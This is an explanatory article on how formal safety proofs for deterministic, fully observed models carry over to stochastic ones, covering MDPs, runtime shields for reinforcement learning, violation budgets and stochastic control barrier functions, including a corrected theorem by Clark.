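# How safety guarantees proved for deterministic, fully observed models fare in stochastic ones

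## What a safety proof claims, and in what kind of model

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do some particular bad thing. Engineers have relied on such proofs for decades in circuits, communication protocols and spacecraft software, and researchers now seek them for robots, learned controllers and more general AI systems. The proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, not the physical machine itself. In the simplest models, every action has exactly one outcome and the whole state is visible. But real wheels slip, sensors misread, and language models generate text partly by chance. How much of the guarantee holds in a model that includes these effects depends on which assumptions the proof relied on.

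A safety guarantee states that a system satisfies a property in a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on proofs for advanced AI, calls for three separate components: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of violation. Either result holds only relative to the world model. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

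The computer scientist Joost-Pieter Katoen says that model checking is only as good as the system model, and a small program in his lecture notes *Model Checking* (2019) illustrates this. Three processes share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third sets x to 0 whenever x equals 200. If each process tests and changes x in one indivisible step, checking three cases proves that x stays between 0 and 200 whenever it starts there. If another process can act between the test and the change, x can leave that range. At x = 200, the subtracting process passes its test, the resetting process sets x to 0, and the subtraction then leaves x at −1. Both results are correct for the same program text, but neither shows which model fits the computer that will run it.

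### Safety properties

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite initial part after which no continuation can repair the violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this initial part a bad prefix. A standard example is mutual exclusion, which is violated when two processes execute a reserved piece of code at the same time.

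A liveness property requires instead that something good eventually happens, for instance that a program finishes. No finite part of an execution can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also pointed out that proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

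Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, to mean whichever specifications of correct behaviour matter most. The narrow sense is worth keeping because some results about random systems hold only because a violation can be identified from a finite trace.

### Four kinds of model

A transition system consists of states, actions, and a relation that lists which states may follow when an action is taken in a given state. *Transition Systems* (Katoen, 2007) defines a system as deterministic if it has at most one starting state and each action in each state leads to at most one next state.

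A robot moves on a strip of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is a pit, and no action gets the robot out of it. In each step the robot can go left, go right or stay. Going left from cell 3 leads only to cell 2. A wall closes the right-hand end, so going right from cell 5 leaves the robot where it is. With a fixed starting cell, this is a deterministic transition system.

Suppose now that the wheels may skid, so that going left from cell 3 ends in cell 2 or cell 1, and the model attaches no likelihood to either. Computer scientists call a transition system with several possible successors nondeterministic, which does not mean random. Katoen writes that such models are useful because they can describe processes that run side by side at unknown speeds, leave freedom to whoever builds the system, and allow for incomplete information. *Transition systems* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the advantage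 that the modeller need not model everything and may, for example, leave out the inputs. A guarantee for such a model has to hold for every successor, however unlikely in reality.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds the probabilities. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) defines it as finite sets of states and actions, with a function that assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states. For example, going left from cell 3 might lead to cell 2 with probability 0.9 and to cell 1 with probability 0.1. The agent sees the state and picks its action by a policy, which many of these papers call a "strategy". A policy may depend on the whole history or only on the current state, and it may pick a definite action or draw one at random. The policy and the starting state together determine the probability of every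 set of runs.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. If the robot's sensor gives the same reading in cells 1 and 2, the robot can't tell them apart from that reading alone, but it can sometimes work out where it is. For example, if it started in cell 3 and its wheels never skid, one step left puts it in cell 2. POMDP policies therefore depend on the history of observations, which makes safety much harder to compute. For MDPs, an algorithm can find the states from which some policy stays safe with probability one in polynomial time, whereas *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) lists the same problem for POMDPs as EXPTIME-complete.

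Every deterministic system is an MDP in which every probability is 0 or 1, and every MDP is a POMDP in which the observation is the state. A theorem about all POMDPs therefore holds for deterministic systems, but a theorem proved only for deterministic systems may not hold for other MDPs and POMDPs.

### The proof on the strip

The property is that the robot never enters cell 0. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write such properties as the statement that, for every starting state in a given set and every t ≥ 0, the state at time t is not unsafe. Their example is also a robot, which follows a fixed policy in a known environment with deterministic dynamics.

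Under the rule "never step left from cell 1", the claim is that a robot starting anywhere in cells 1 to 5 never leaves them. At time 0 it is in these cells by assumption. Suppose it is in one of them, cell k, at time t. If it stays, it is still in k. If it steps right, it reaches k + 1, or remains in 5 because of the wall. If it steps left, the rule ensures that k is at least 2, so it lands in k − 1, which is at least 1. In every case it is in cells 1 to 5 at time t + 1, and so, by induction, at all times.

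The invariant is the set of cells 1 to 5. Those five cells and three actions make fifteen pairs, the rule removes one, and checking the remaining fourteen covers an unlimited future. The proof also works for every policy that obeys the rule, including one that tosses a coin among the permitted moves and one that never moves at all. (The second is safe and useless, which is why designers usually want a liveness property too.)

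Five features of the model carried the argument:

- One outcome per action. "If it stays, it is still in k" has no second branch. If staying in cell 1 could also slide the robot into the pit, that case would fail.
- A known map. The pit is at cell 0 and nowhere else. With another pit at cell 4 the induction would still go through line by line, but it would prove the wrong thing.
- A visible position. The rule mentions cell 1, so the robot has to know when it is there. A sensor that reads 2 in cell 1 permits the fatal step.
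- A policy executed as written. A neural policy, that is, one computed by a neural network, may give "left" in cell 1 a probability of 0.0001. A thousand test runs could easily miss this, and the rule no longer holds.
- Exact computation. Suppose the controller tracks the position by adding up tenths of a cell. Ten additions of 0.1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic come to 0.9999999999999999, so a test for "position equals 1" fails in cell 1 and the rule never triggers.

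A modeller can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the others. For example, a robot's wheels may skid while its sensor is perfect, or it may move exactly as commanded but have a poor sensor. Each combination is a different world model, and the modeller has to check again how much of the guarantee still holds.

Sometimes nearly all of the guarantee remains. Suppose "left" moves the robot either one cell or two, with no probabilities given, and the other moves are unchanged. The old rule fails because a step left from cell 2 may end in the pit. If the rule also forbids that step, the induction again proves the full guarantee, though the robot has slightly less freedom of movement.

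This list of assumptions is typical of the field, though textbooks divide it up differently. The textbook chapter *Deterministic Planning* assumes a single agent, deterministic actions, no outside events, full observability and discrete time. The strip meets all of these assumptions, since nobody pushes the robot and nothing happens between steps. Research also relies on such assumptions. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods for verifying learned policies assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated.

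### Four strengths of claim

In a deterministic system with a fixed start and a deterministic policy, there is only one run, and it either enters the pit or does not. If the model includes chance, "the robot is safe" can mean several things, which differ in how they treat probability and in their horizon, the length of time the guarantee covers.

| Strength | What it means on the strip |
|---|---|
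| Surely | No possible run enters cell 0 |
| Almost surely | The probability of never entering cell 0 is 1 |
| With probability at least 1 − p, infinite horizon | The probability of never entering cell 0 is at least 1 − p |
| With probability at least 1 − p, finite horizon | The probability of not entering cell 0 in the first n steps is at least 1 − p |

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) explains that "surely" in an MDP means ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary that may pick any possible successor. Each claim in the table implies those below it, and the interesting question is when a claim also implies one above it.

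For a safety property in a finite MDP, a policy that is almost surely safe is also surely safe. If some possible run enters the pit, it does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and the robot is not safe with probability one. Doyen and colleagues report a stronger equivalence as a known result: if for every ε > 0 some policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, then some policy is surely safe. This holds because, from a state where no policy is surely safe, every action has at least one possible outcome that brings the robot closer to the pit. If the MDP has n states and its smallest positive transition probability is p, the robot therefore enters the pit within n steps with probability at least pⁿ under any policy. This bound may be tiny, but it is positive and the same for every policy, so the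 probability of staying safe cannot be made arbitrarily close to 1.

Unlike a safety property, a liveness property can hold with probability 1 without holding on every possible run. If each step right succeeds only half the time, a robot that keeps trying will almost surely reach cell 5, but it could still fail forever. For safety properties, the two conditions coincide when the model is finite, but they may not under continuous noise.

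An almost-sure safety guarantee in a finite MDP remains valid even if every probability in the model is wrong, as long as the model is right about which transitions are possible. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) states that the set of states from which almost-sure safety is achievable depends only on which transitions have positive probability. A guarantee of safety with probability 1 − p, where p > 0, can fail if the model's probabilities are wrong.

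A policy may be able to keep a robot safe with probability at least 1 − p even when no policy can keep it safe almost surely. Suppose only cell 1 is icy, and any move begun there ends in the pit with probability 0.1. A robot that starts on cell 1, moves right immediately and never returns is safe forever with probability 0.9, and no policy can do better.

A guarantee over a finite horizon is weaker still. If the risk on the ice is reduced to 0.001 per step and the robot stays in cell 1, it survives 100 steps with probability about 0.905 and 1,000 steps with probability about 0.37. Over an infinite horizon it falls in almost surely. A figure such as "99.9 per cent safe" therefore means little without the number of steps it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a property proved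 in it for those steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Why researchers start with deterministic toys

Models are simplified partly out of necessity. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) begins by remarking that modelling a complex environment generally requires simplifying assumptions. The classical assumptions are a finite, static world with one actor and no uncertainty. Proofs under these assumptions are short enough to check by hand, as on the strip.

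Small exact models also allow exhaustive search. A model checker is a program that examines every state of a finite model, so, unlike testing, it does not favour the likeliest scenarios. Exhaustive search becomes difficult as models grow, and ten robots on separate strips of six cells already have about 60 million joint states. When a property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which on the strip is a list of moves that anyone can replay. A single run is often not enough to refute a claim such as "safe with probability at least 0.99", and the counterexample is then a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than 0.01.

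Exact search has worked well in practice. Katoen cites its discovery of an error in the Needham–Schroeder security protocol that had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and of 270 real bugs in 140 device drivers during the development of Windows 7. On NASA's Curiosity rover, model checking found several subtle flaws in critical software that 145 code reviews had missed. Model checkers for such software usually allow several successors and use no probabilities, so these successes are better evidence for exact search than for the assumption that each action has one outcome.

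Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's textbook on planning and acting starts from the simplest deterministic models. They consider complete advance plans feasible where the environment is predictable and well modelled, as on a manufacturing line. Where mistakes have serious consequences or can't be reversed, they note, one often has to engineer the environment to prevent events that the model leaves out. In open domains, where outside events are hard to model, they expect plans to fail and treat replanning as a normal part of acting.

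## Random transitions and runtime shields

On the strip, the rule "never step left from cell 1" kept the robot out of the pit whatever else it did. A shield enforces such a rule while the system runs, by checking each action against a world model and blocking those that are unsafe according to the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent might have to fall into the pit before it learns to avoid it. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden action afterwards. In both cases the proof covers only the shield and its world model, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

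### Building a classical shield

The construction needs a finite model that lists the possible successors of every action in every state. It works backwards from the harm:

1. Mark the unsafe states. On the strip, this is cell 0.
2. Mark every further state in which each available action has at least one possible successor that already carries a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds no new marks.
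4. In each unmarked state, permit exactly those actions whose possible successors are all unmarked.

An unmarked state always has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as solving a game in which the environment picks the next state and tries to force a violation. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the model. On the deterministic strip, the robot can stay in cell 1 or move right from it, so the first pass adds no marks, and step 4 forbids only moving left from cell 1, which is the rule the earlier proof assumed.

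A hot-water tank example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper shows why the marking has to run backwards. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If nothing flows out, three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so a controller that opens the valve at 94 litres may fill the tank before it is allowed to close the valve again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank must also never run dry, and three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

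Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is safety, meaning that no run violates the property as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The proof uses the same induction as for the strip, with the unmarked states as the invariant.

The second guarantee is that the shield blocks no more than it must. If it blocks an action, the environment can force a violation after that action, and since the property is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps. The proof then constructs an MDP that fits the model and gives every possible successor the same probability. In that MDP, those finitely many steps have positive probability, so once the agent has taken the action, nothing it does later can bring the risk back to zero. A shield that permitted the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that fits the model. (The real environment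 may be less dangerous than that one, in which case the shield blocks some harmless actions.)

### A strip on which the robot can always slip

Suppose the strip slopes a little towards the pit. At each step, the robot slips one cell to the left with probability e, whatever action it chose. Otherwise the action works as before.

In cell 1, all three actions can now end in the pit, so the first pass marks cell 1. In cell 2, all three can end in cell 1, so the second pass marks cell 2. After five passes every cell is marked, and the shield permits no action. This happens for both e = 0.1 and e = 0.000000001, because the procedure depends only on whether a slip is possible.

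This result is correct over an infinite horizon. From any cell, five slips in a row are enough to put the robot in the pit, so in every block of five steps it falls with probability at least e⁵, whatever its policy. It survives m such blocks with probability at most (1 − e⁵)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows, so the robot falls almost surely for any e above zero.

But some policies take far longer to fail than others. With e = 0.001, a robot that stays in cell 1 has the same risk as in the earlier ice example, about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps. A robot that starts in cell 5 and always tries to go right falls after about 10¹⁵ steps on average, or about 30 million years at one step a second. Its risk over the first 1,000 steps is about one in a trillion. Both robots stay safe forever with probability zero, so an infinite-horizon guarantee doesn't distinguish between them.

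Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute a shield where no safe action exists, and they advise lowering the requirement in practice. They consider it too optimistic to ignore rare sensor and motor failures, and too pessimistic to assume that these parts always fail. So they assign probabilities to the failures and often require safety only over a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. They limit the horizon because an event with a small probability at every moment will eventually happen with probability one.

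That reason applies only to hazards the agent can't escape. In the earlier example where only cell 1 was icy, the robot got off the ice with probability 0.9 and was safe from then on, so an infinite horizon still separated good policies from bad ones. On the slope, the robot can slip in any cell, so the risk never ends.

### When the probabilities do not matter

The classical shield failed on the slope because random slipping left no action in cell 1 that was certain to avoid the pit. If a safe action always remains, the shield still guarantees safety despite the randomness. Suppose the wheels slip only when they turn, so that "stay" always works but either move may take the robot one cell left. The shield now has to block both moves in cell 1 but can still permit "stay", so the first pass adds no marks and cells 1 to 5 are again an invariant. The robot never enters the pit on any possible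 run, however often its wheels slip. But it becomes less useful, because it can never leave cell 1 once it enters.

Sure and almost-sure safety coincide in a finite MDP, so a shield that required only almost-sure safety would still block both moves. A designer who accepts no risk therefore loses nothing by treating chance as an adversary. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state that if the permitted probability of a violation is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged, including randomized ones.

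### Why a limit on each action does not limit the run

When safety cannot be guaranteed, a designer can permit some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a setting δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. It permits only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0.

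A simpler rule compares the risk of each action with a fixed limit. Pranger and Könighofer use this rule in TempestPy, a software library they built to connect shields with standard learning software (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If no action in a state meets the limit, TempestPy falls back on the least risky ones.

Neither rule bounds the risk of a whole run. Both calculations assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but neither rule forces it to. On the slope with e = 0.001, suppose the designer sets a limit of 0.01 per action, calculated over the next 1,000 steps. A robot that stays in cell 1 for one step and then heads right has a risk of about 0.002, so the shield permits "stay". The calculation is the same at the next step, so the shield permits "stay" again. If the robot stays 1,000 times, each time with the shield's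 permission, the probability that it has fallen is 63 per cent.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the design choice with a run of four steps. In each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The limit on the probability of failure over the whole run is also 0.1, and a policy that takes B at most once meets it. If the shield checks each B separately, it permits all four, and an agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. To enforce the overall limit, the shield must track whether the agent has already taken B.

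The same problem affects current tools. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code sets a risk limit of 0.05 over 15 steps. Their library's numerical methods make each risk figure reliable, but the figure is still the risk of taking one action and then behaving as safely as possible. If every state offers a perfectly safe action and one that fails with probability 0.05, the shield always permits the risky one, and an agent that takes it 15 times fails with probability about 0.54. The problem is worse on the slope with an infinite horizon, because every action there has risk 1. All of them tie as the least risky, so by TempestPy's definition the fallback permits even a step from cell 1 into the pit.

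Comparing an action with the safest alternative also has problems. If a perfectly safe action exists, the smallest risk is 0, and for any δ above zero the rule blocks every action with any risk, just as the classical shield would. If the smallest risk is above zero, risks can again accumulate. In an example from Heck and colleagues, every run faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1, and the agent can first take two optional risks of 0.1 each. Either option alone less than doubles the smallest achievable risk, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits both. Taking both raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 to 0.271.

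### Why no ordinary shield keeps both guarantees

A shield that remembers the whole run can add up the risks the agent has already taken, but Heck and colleagues show that it still can't always provide both guarantees of the classical shield. They also let the shield use the probabilities with which the policy chose its earlier actions. They call a shield safe if it turns every policy into one that meets the overall limit, and permissive if it leaves every policy that already meets the limit unchanged. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that some MDP with five states and no cycles has no shield that is both safe and permissive.

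Their five-state example for a failure limit of 0.5 starts with a fair coin toss that sends the agent to a left or right room. Each room has a safe action, which leads to a good final state, and a bad action, which always leads to the unsafe one. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room, left or right, fails with probability 0.5, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

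Suppose the agent is in the left room and picks the bad action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy that would have acted safely in the right room, so it isn't permissive. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the bad action in the right room, because otherwise the policy that takes the bad action in both rooms would go through unchanged. But blocking it there interferes with the policy that takes it only in the right room. Changing the probabilities of the first step extends the argument to other limits.

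No better algorithm can remove this limitation, because the probability of a violation is a sum over all the branches a run might have taken, and a shield observes only one of them. In the left room, it can't observe what the policy would have done in the right room. This doesn't matter when the limit on that probability is zero, because a single bad branch then makes the policy unsafe, so the shield can check each branch separately.

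Heck and colleagues then construct shields that give up part of one guarantee. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the observed history, weighting each step by the probability of having reached it, and assumes the policy took the safest actions on the unseen branches. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on the observed branch fit at least one safe policy. In the two-room example, the shield permits both bad actions because each adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total and so just meets the limit, and the resulting policy is certain to fail.

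The pessimistic shield assumes the worst possible behavior from the policy on unseen branches. It keeps every run within the limit, but in the two-room example it permits only the safe actions. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

Saturated shields, as the paper calls them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the bad action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others split the risk between the rooms, for instance by permitting the bad action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. A saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and choosing one means deciding which safe policies to forbid.

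To approach a saturated shield, the method starts with one that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's behaviour and permits each recorded choice if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. The order of the log matters because early additions can rule out later ones. The shield can also be updated during operation, after each episode. Updating it after every step would break the guarantee, even though each successive shield is safe on its own. In the left room, the update would permit the bad action on the left, and on another run from the same original shield, it would permit the bad action on the right. The shield would therefore never block a policy that takes both.

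The experiments compared these shields on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, the largest with about 87,000 states. The table gives three results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. "Additive" is a per-action shield that limits added risk by a difference instead of a ratio. "From log" is the incremental method, which used one million steps of the agent's behaviour. Each shield's entry gives the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

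| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive | From log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.000; 2.0% | 0.000; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.000; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 84.8% |
| Drone delivery (smaller task), 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% |

In the power-management and drone rows, the additive shield blocked nothing, and the agent broke the limit just as it would have without one. In the corridor, it blocked as much as the classical shield. The shield built from the log allowed exactly the permitted risk in each case.

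The advantage of the shield built from the log depends on the agent. When the agent in the smaller drone task acted at random, this shield permitted 72.2 per cent of choices, no more than the classical shield did. A version that uses only the current state, not the history, permitted 81.2 per cent at a limit of 0.2. A random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, which would explain why permissions tied to single histories helped it so little.

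The new shields also need more computation and memory, though the amounts are modest. With the reward-seeking agent and a limit of 0.2, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions a second and added at most 11 megabytes of memory. The shield that updates during operation handled 700 to 1,800 decisions a second and added at most 432 megabytes.

### Spending a violation budget

Another way to control the total is to carry the remaining risk along as part of the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state a number between 0 and 1, which a later paper from the same line of work calls the violation budget. It is the probability of a violation that the run may still spend. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice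 if it meets two conditions:

- The expected next budget, averaged over the possible next states with their probabilities, is at most the current budget.
- No next state receives a budget below the smallest risk achievable from there. An unsafe state therefore always takes a budget of 1.

Suppose the current budget is 0.05, and the agent considers an action that fails immediately with probability 0.02. If b is the budget after survival, the first condition requires 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × b ≤ 0.05, so b can be at most 0.03 / 0.98, or about 0.031. A second such action leaves about 0.011. The shield then blocks a third, since its risk of 0.02 exceeds the remaining budget. Two such actions together fail with probability 0.0396, and a third would raise the total to 0.0588. The agent could still take the third action with probability 0.54 and a safe one otherwise, because the condition also averages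 over the agent's own random choices.

The proof uses induction, as on the strip, but the states now include a budget. It shows that the current budget is at least the probability of a violation within the next n steps. For n = 0, this holds because an unsafe state has budget 1 and every other budget is at least 0. For n + 1 steps, the probability of a violation is the average, over the next states, of the probability of a violation within n steps from there. By the induction hypothesis, that average is at most the expected next budget, which by the first condition is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds for every finite n, and since every violation of a safety property happens within finitely many steps, it also holds over an infinite horizon.

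The second condition ensures that the agent never reaches a state in which the shield must block every action. It also shows when the method can't help. On the slope, the smallest achievable risk over an infinite horizon is 1 in every cell, so the robot can't start with a budget below 1. If the designer adds a step counter to the state and requires safety over 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.01 lets the robot spend ten steps in cell 1 before it has to leave permanently, whereas the limit of 0.01 per action would have let it spend all 1,000 there.

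*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a budget shield permits only safe policies and, if its figures for the smallest achievable risks are exact, rules out no safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the budget shield receives information that Heck and colleagues' shields do not. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it between the left and right rooms before the coin falls. To take the bad action on the left, it needs a budget of 1 there, which leaves 0 for the right. This division commits the agent on a branch that the run may never visit, and an ordinary shield has no information about that commitment.

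Unlike the classical shield, however, a budget shield cannot work as a filter around any finished policy. It needs an agent that can divide its budget sensibly among the possible outcomes, and in practice the agent has to learn this together with its task. Standard learning algorithms can do so because the shielded problem is still an MDP, with a larger state. If the permitted probability of a violation is zero, there is no budget to divide, and Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall note that their shield is then almost the same as the classical one.

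The budget rule also uses the transition probabilities, whereas the classical shield needs only the list of possible successor states. The 2026 paper replaces exact probabilities with ranges estimated from data. Shields for agents that can't see the whole state are a separate problem.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a given model of the environment, and its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk. Its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments, where each action leads to a single next state, so the agent doesn't have to divide the budget among chance outcomes. For stochastic environments, the paper suggests learning an extra function to guide the division, but leaves this to future work.

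## Continuous noise and barrier functions

A shield marks states one at a time, which is impossible for a drone or a robot arm whose position and speed can take any value. Control engineers instead describe the safe region with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The proof must show that h never falls below zero.

### The condition without noise

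A common condition is that h never falls faster than at rate h, or dh/dt ≥ −h. The system may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as h shrinks. If h starts positive, this condition keeps it positive. The product eᵗh changes at rate eᵗ(dh/dt + h), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls below its starting value h(0). This means h is always at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which is positive.

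Suppose the strip is now a continuous line, the pit covers everything at or below x = 0, and h(x) = x. The condition permits leftward speeds up to x. If an operator tells the robot to drive left at speed 1 from x = 3, the robot can hold that speed until x = 1. After that, a filter has to cut its speed to x, and the robot approaches the pit without ever reaching it. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, describe such a filter, which changes the operator's command only when the command would break the condition. It never needs a speed greater than the operator asked for.

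Engineers also use barrier functions to verify a finished controller. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) states the guarantee for a deterministic system, which is that no trajectory from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. This is sure safety over an infinite horizon, the strongest of the four kinds of claim.

### What Brownian motion adds

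The standard model of continuous noise is Brownian motion, a random path W that starts at 0. Its change over any period of length t is independent of its past and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t. The state x of a system with this noise follows the stochastic differential equation dx = a dt + σ dW, where a is the drift, or systematic push, and σ is the strength of the noise.

Noise adds a term to the average rate of change of h. Without noise, the change in h over a short time dt is its slope times the change in x, because the square of the change in x is small enough to ignore. But noise typically moves x by about σ√dt in that time. The square of this is σ²dt, which is proportional to dt, like the effect of the drift, so it can't be ignored. The average rate of change of h is therefore h′a + ½σ²h″, where a is the drift and h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives of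 h. The second term is called the Itô term.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) gives an example in which the Itô term determines whether a system is stable. Without noise, a system with drift 0.4x grows exponentially. If noise of strength σx is added, the logarithm of x changes at an average rate of 0.4 − σ²/2, because the second derivative of log x is −1/x². At σ = 1 this rate is −0.1, so the noise stabilises the system and x shrinks towards zero on almost every run. A certificate that leaves out the Itô term therefore applies to a different system.

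### A theorem that failed

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended the barrier condition to noisy systems by requiring the average rate of change of h, including the Itô term, to be at least −h. Clark's theorem stated that a system that starts in the safe region and always meets this condition stays there for all time "with probability 1". Because the condition is linear in the control, a small onboard computer can find a safe command at every instant. In Clark's simulations, a group of agents avoided collisions and still reached their destinations.

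The theorem is false, and *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. Let x be Brownian motion with no drift, and let h(x) = x, so that the safe region is x ≥ 0. The drift and the second derivative of h are both zero, so the average rate of change of h is 0. The condition therefore requires 0 ≥ −h, which is true everywhere in the safe region. Yet x is normally distributed around its starting point with a variance that grows without limit, so the probability that it stays in the safe region is less than one.

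The probability of leaving by time T follows from symmetry. A run that has reached zero by then is equally likely to be above or below zero at T, so the probability that a run reaches zero by T is twice the probability that it is below zero at T. From x = 1, this gives about 32 per cent by time 1 and 92 per cent by time 100. As T grows, the probability tends to 100 per cent, so the true probability of staying safe forever is 0, whereas the theorem gave 1.

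The condition constrains the average position, which stays at 1 forever. But at time 100, 46 per cent of runs are below zero, and others are far enough to the right to balance them. Without noise, there is only one run, so a bound on the average is also a bound on that run.

The proof fails because its induction does not cover all of time. Clark picked a level θ between zero and the starting value of h, divided time into alternating stretches in which h is above θ and below it, and used induction to carry a bound from each stretch to the next. On the original strip, induction over steps 0, 1, 2 and so on reaches every moment. But a Brownian path that reaches θ crosses it infinitely often in any period afterwards, however short. In their example, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times after the start coincide almost surely. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many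 stretches without getting past that one instant.

Andrew Clark, who proved the original theorem, co-wrote the correction with two others. By then other researchers had built on the result, and So and colleagues list five papers that used its guarantee, including work on networked agents and on robots that are uncertain of their own state. Before the correction, in 2022, Nishimura and Hoshino had pointed out that the theorem contradicted another published result, and they gave an example of a system that meets the theorem's condition but can still leave the safe set.

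### A push that grows without limit

Clark's paper also contained a reciprocal barrier, B = 1/h, which goes to infinity at the boundary. Its condition limits how fast B may rise on average. Clark's proof for this barrier used the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample. They instead proved the result by finding, for any time t and any small probability δ, a level that B exceeds before t with probability at most δ. It follows that, almost surely, B stays finite and the system never reaches the boundary.

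Because of the Itô term, this condition requires the controller to push h upwards near the boundary. Let m be the average rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h. The first derivative of 1/h is −1/h² and the second is 2/h³, so B changes at an average rate of −m/h² + s²/h³. Keeping this rate at or below a limit β requires m ≥ s²/h − βh². Close to the boundary, βh² vanishes and the controller has to push h upwards at a rate of about s²/h, whereas Clark's failed condition, m ≥ −h, required no upward push. With s = 1, s²/h is 10 at h = 0.1 and 1,000 at h = 0.001.

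An unlimited push is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because it also has to grow fast enough. So and colleagues work out the exact rate for pushes of the form m = γs²/hᵖ:

- If p is below 1 and the noise doesn't fade out, the system reaches the boundary in finite time with positive probability. This includes a push of 1/√h, which grows without limit.
- If p is above 1, the system never reaches the boundary.
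- If p equals 1, the system never reaches the boundary when γ is at least ½, but it can when γ is smaller.

The logarithm of h shows why the minimum γ is ½. At the boundary, log h is minus infinity, and with p = 1 its average rate of change is (γ − ½)s²/h². It therefore drifts away from the boundary when γ is above ½ and towards it when γ is below ½, moving faster the closer it gets. The reciprocal barrier requires a γ of about 1 near the boundary, which is twice the minimum.

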